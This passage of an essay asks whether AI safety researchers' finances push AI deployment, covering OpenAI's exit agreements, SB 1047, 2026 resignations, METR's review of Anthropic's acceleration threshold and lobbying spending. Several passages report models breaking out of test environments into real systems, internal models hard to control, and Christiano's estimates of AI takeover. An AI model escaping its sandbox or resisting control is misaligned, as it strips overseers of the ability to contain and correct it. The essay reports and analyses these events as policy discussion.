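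That conclusion goes too far, because METR took no payment from Anthropic. Even if Bass's figures are right, they show that some funders would have less to give if Anthropic's shares collapsed, not that METR softened a finding to prevent that. But he identifies a real problem, since a researcher can depend on a company's share price without being paid by the company.

Expecting gifts could strengthen that dependence before any arrive. Coefficient Giving is helping organisations grow now, partly so they can use a "potential wave" of new donations. It says nobody knows how much will come, or when. If an organisation doubles its staff because it expects gifts from Anthropic employees, its managers will have more salaries to pay and so a reason to hope Anthropic's shares hold their value. MacKenzie described a similar pattern in technological trajectories.

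### The case that it doesn't

Many AI safety researchers advance their careers by finding problems with AI, whereas missile engineers could advance theirs by building a better missile. An evaluator who shows that a model deceives its users gains standing, and may attract more funding, even if the finding delays a product, so the obvious bias is towards alarm. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the partisan advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, accuses evaluators of using fears about AI to put themselves in charge of overseeing it. Its case relies heavily on evaluators' political views and connections, which don't show that their findings are wrong. But if the criticism is right, safety researchers are a constituency for regulation and could resist evidence that AI is safer than they feared.

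Much of their work would also be needed during a pause. A government that stopped companies from training more powerful models would want to know whether anyone was cheating, how dangerous the existing models were and when it would be safe to start again. Evaluation and interpretability could help with all three. In that respect, these researchers are more like the seismologists who worked on detecting nuclear tests than the bomb designers, since their skills would make a ban easier to enforce.

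A pause in AI development could still cost safety researchers money. If AI shares fell, donations from AI employees would fall too, and governments would have to decide whether to fund the work instead. The United States kept its nuclear weapons laboratories funded by paying for stockpile stewardship. Researchers who doubted they would get similar support might prefer slower development to a complete stop.

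The size of the AI business is a better reason to doubt that safety funding drives deployment. Anthropic raised $26 billion privately on top of its public offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). All the funders on Manifund's list together expect to give less than 2% of what Anthropic raised from the two in 2026. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company also has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Its investors and suppliers would press for deployment even if every safety nonprofit closed.

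In the simple model of wrongful use, this makes the chance of use without research very high. If companies would deploy an unacceptable system 90% of the time without safety research, the research could raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points but could lower it by much more. A funder considering a grant in 2026 therefore has less reason to worry about creating momentum than the first funders of solar geoengineering did.

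Safety-minded donors and investors had more influence in 2017 and 2021, when the companies were small and a few tens of millions of dollars could make a noticeable difference. Hughes thought outsiders could steer a technology most easily at that stage. The donors and investors used some of that influence to help AI developers grow. Others might have invested in their place, so nobody can say how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of their money.

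The mechanism fits safety researchers employed by developers much better than those who work elsewhere. Developers' employees may own shares in the company, their employer can control what they publish about its systems, and part of their job is to make a product ready to sell. Researchers at nonprofits and in government mostly don't own shares and can publish more freely, but some need developers' permission to do their work.

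That difference could shrink after spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will be able to give away most of their shares. Nonprofits that keep donated shares, or hire staff expecting more gifts the next year, would have a lasting stake in the company's success, while those that sell the shares at once would depend on the price only until the gift arrives.

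## What AI safety researchers have done when findings and funding conflict

An employee who owns shares in an AI developer has a reason to keep quiet about its faults, but people often act against their financial interests. In several disputes since 2023, safety researchers stood to lose money, a job or access to a company if they spoke up.

### OpenAI's departures and exit agreements

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he returned within five days. The signatories included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him.

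Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, so they stood to lose money if it didn't go ahead. Many also trusted Altman or feared for their jobs. The revolt shows that a company's staff can overrule the people meant to supervise it, and it took far less time than the artificial-heart contractors had needed to overrule Lenfant. It doesn't show that employees ignored a safety finding, because the board hadn't cited one.

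Sutskever also co-led a team with Jan Leike that studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team, and before the end of the month Leike joined Anthropic, another company building the same technology.

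In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that employees leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. They also had to keep the promise secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI these powers. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was releasing former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

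The exit agreements are good evidence that a financial stake can suppress bad news. But Jamieson expected researchers to promote their technology because they gained from it, whereas here the employer used the researchers' gains to keep them quiet. The arrangement also collapsed quickly after one person refused to sign and a reporter obtained the documents.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar staff from criticizing their employer over risks, and to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards and regulators. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

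### Employees and California's SB 1047

Later that summer, some employees publicly supported California's SB 1047, a bill that their own companies opposed. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

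OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI's safety staff, wrote to state officials to dispute the company's position. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

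Anthropic, which was founded by safety researchers, took a position in between. It asked for amendments that would weaken the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company may have been protecting its business, but it could also have sincerely thought that the first version was badly designed, as some people with no stake in the company did.

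Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that Anthropic supported. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers, which gave the employees who had backed SB 1047 some of what they wanted.

### What people will sign

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, but it included no specific actions for them to take.

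They did not sign a much more demanding statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that companies could develop it safely. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

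The best-known signatories did not work for the leading AI developers, so few of them were putting a salary at risk. Hinton had left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely. Most of the developers' employees did not sign, and it is hard to tell whether this was because of their jobs or because they disagreed with a ban. People who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build are also less likely to take a job building it.

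Many more of the developers' own employees signed a third statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 employees who signed include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement warns that AI could soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, in case the world needs them, but news coverage, such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented the statement as a call for the slowdown itself.

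That request was easy for an employer to accept, and several senior managers signed it. Employees could sign it and keep training more powerful models. But the statement also gives an insider's description of a form of momentum, in which each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

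### Resignations in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers who worked on safeguards left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February. Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew the most attention. He had spent three years as a researcher at the two companies, and said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

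That summer, models from both companies had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The companies had paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring. Coxon's broader objection was that competition mattered more to the companies than safety did, and that extra monitoring would not change this.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with the researcher who resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considered this the main difference from earlier resignations because they were key members of staff. Two years earlier, the OpenAI employees who asked for a right to warn had hidden their names.

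Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Within a week, the chief executives of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*. They had probably been considering it already, and a single resignation is unlikely to have changed their minds. Anthropic still sold shares to the public two months later, and investors could buy them knowing that its chief executive thought the industry was moving too fast.

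### METR and a factor of two

METR depends on Anthropic for access rather than money, but it has criticised the company several times.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

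The next dispute was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met if progress reaches, or Anthropic expects it to reach, twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, notes that the company had updated this threshold since its previous report.

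In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

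The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. It matters only because Anthropic had set its threshold at 2, which gave it a reason to prefer a figure slightly below that. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, while its own staff were unsure.

METR's assessment in November estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny sets out how uncertain this was:

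| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

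Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the removed evidence, went further, writing in her own name that the threshold appeared to have already been crossed. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism may have sped up this change, although Anthropic had been moving towards it before METR published.

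METR showed independence from Anthropic when it published an unwelcome finding two weeks before the company's share sale, even though it knew that criticising the company's removals might affect its future access. It also disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had turned it down. A colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

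But Anthropic still controlled what the public saw. According to METR, much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Leike had complained about how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, and outsiders still cannot find out what share a developer's safety teams receive.

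Companies do not always remove this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In October 2026 Anthropic had the right to veto another METR review, on the risk of its models pursuing goals that nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and asked only for small changes. The topic may explain the difference, since figures on research speed are more useful to competitors.

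Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment at all and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. A company might remove evidence to keep it from competitors or to avoid embarrassment. If legislators read the full version in private, competitors would learn nothing, but the company could no longer hide anything embarrassing from the government.

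Anthropic's staff also disagreed about whether to raise the official level of risk. The company had its model Claude review part of the August report and published the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the review, which called the decision "genuinely contested inside the company". Senior people argued on both sides, and those who wanted to raise the level won. The review also objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave.

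### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 and sits on its safety committee. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them.

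A week later, the OpenAI board member put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He wanted AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they could protect them from theft, which he thought would take at least months and possibly a year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Otherwise, if developers later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their methods and carry on. Unsophisticated intruders had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

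He was speaking as a private citizen and acknowledged that few people share his view. His argument also assumes that a company with better security would use it to slow down. If the company carried on at full speed, the pause would have protected its lead over competitors without making the technology much safer.

Harold Agnew had also been an expert with access to the people in charge, and he used that access to argue for more nuclear tests. Christiano used his public standing to argue against work by the company he helps to oversee. He was probably freer to do so than DeWitt was at Livermore, because DeWitt depended on the laboratory for his job and secrecy rules limited what he could say. Christiano also runs his own research organisation, the Alignment Research Center, where he could work if he lost his role at OpenAI.

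Paul Christiano does not oppose building advanced AI in every circumstance. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that no current method had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, but he hoped that AI systems would help find a solution. On that view, some further development is part of the safety plan, so a sincere safety researcher can have a reason to continue that has nothing to do with money.

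### Employees who doubt their own models

On 24 November Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the broadest account of doubts inside the companies. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem. Others wanted companies to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

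OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Both companies' leaders had already publicly called for restraint. Altman had promoted a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had written that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

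The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many were safety researchers or how many colleagues disagreed with them. But they had built the models, and many own shares whose value depends on them. They told a reporter that customers shouldn't have the models, which is the opposite of what a lobby for deployment would say.

One option discussed was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would prevent public release but not deployment, because a model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer is already in use. Anthropic made a similar point when it told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A developer that kept its best model to itself could even gain an advantage, since the model would speed up its research and competitors couldn't use it.

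### Models that developers held back

Developers have delayed or limited releases for safety reasons on several occasions:

| Model | Concern | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news and spam | Released smaller versions first, and the full model after nine months |
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | Speeding up competition | Used it for research and kept it from the public for about a year |
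| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Misuse of a model that nobody could recall | Postponed it for several weeks of further tests |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Great skill at finding security flaws | Gave access only to selected organisations |
| A recent Anthropic model, 2026 | Weak security | Delayed the first stage of training |

These decisions suggest that developers don't always release a product as soon as it works. But in these cases, no developer abandoned a model because of a safety finding. Most of the delays gave staff time to run tests or add safeguards, so the company could then release the model with more confidence.

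Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 shows how competition can undo restraint. The company said it released Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 did much to narrow that gap. Holding Claude back no longer did much to slow the race, so the original reason for waiting had mostly gone. By then ChatGPT had millions of users, and Anthropic had to compete for customers it might have reached first. The next company to consider waiting would know that it could lose customers in the same way.

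### Who paid for the lobbying

Most of the money spent against AI regulation in the 2026 US elections did not come from safety researchers or their funders. This suggests that safety researchers are not the main supporters of deployment, since we would otherwise expect them or their funders to have been prominent in that campaign.

Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, began in August 2025 and raised about $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups and planned to spend $65 million on state politicians friendly to the industry.

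On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These sums predate most of the campaign, but the industry groups had a large early advantage.

Investors and executives led the political push for deployment. Brockman is an engineer who co-founded OpenAI, so he is closer to the technologists in Evangelista's account of new weapons than to an outside financier. But he isn't a safety researcher, and many safety researchers had supported the kind of law his group was fighting.

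Anthropic's donation is harder to classify. The company makes its money from deployment, but it did not donate to prevent regulation. Critics such as David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. A law that applies only to the largest developers would be a poor way to do that, though a company with a big safety staff might find the rules easier to follow than its rivals would.

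### Which conduct fits momentum

The conduct of safety researchers mostly contradicts the simple lobby theory, which predicts behaviour from financial interest alone. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, Coxon resigned and METR risked its access. Other employees asked for a law that their companies opposed.

The companies' handling of the findings fits momentum better. OpenAI made employees' shares conditional on their silence, and Anthropic removed the evidence that mattered most to METR's conclusions. Both kept developing more powerful models while their leaders said the pace was dangerous. The weaker claim, that momentum makes decisions less responsive to evidence, can hold even if researchers hide nothing. Their clear warnings can still have little effect if investors, customers and competitors all push companies to continue.

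Jamieson's supporters could reply that some of these critics, including Christiano, helped create the pressure they now complain about. A researcher can contribute to momentum for years and oppose it after it has become too strong for her to stop.

### The people nobody can count

Public critics are easy to find but may not be typical. OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to keep the agreements themselves secret, so before May 2024 a former employee's silence was almost no evidence of her opinion. A current employee who keeps quiet might agree with the company, fear for her job or think she can do more good from inside. People who leave over safety may publicly give another reason, such as wanting a rest.

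Departures also change the balance of opinion among the remaining staff. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 40 think its models are too dangerous. If 20 of those 40 leave, the worried share falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind. A manager who surveyed the staff before and after could conclude that confidence in the company was growing.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He was a critic estimating from outside the company, and some of those who left may have had other reasons. But if he was roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half the people most likely to object to a dangerous release, and some of them went to work for its competitors.
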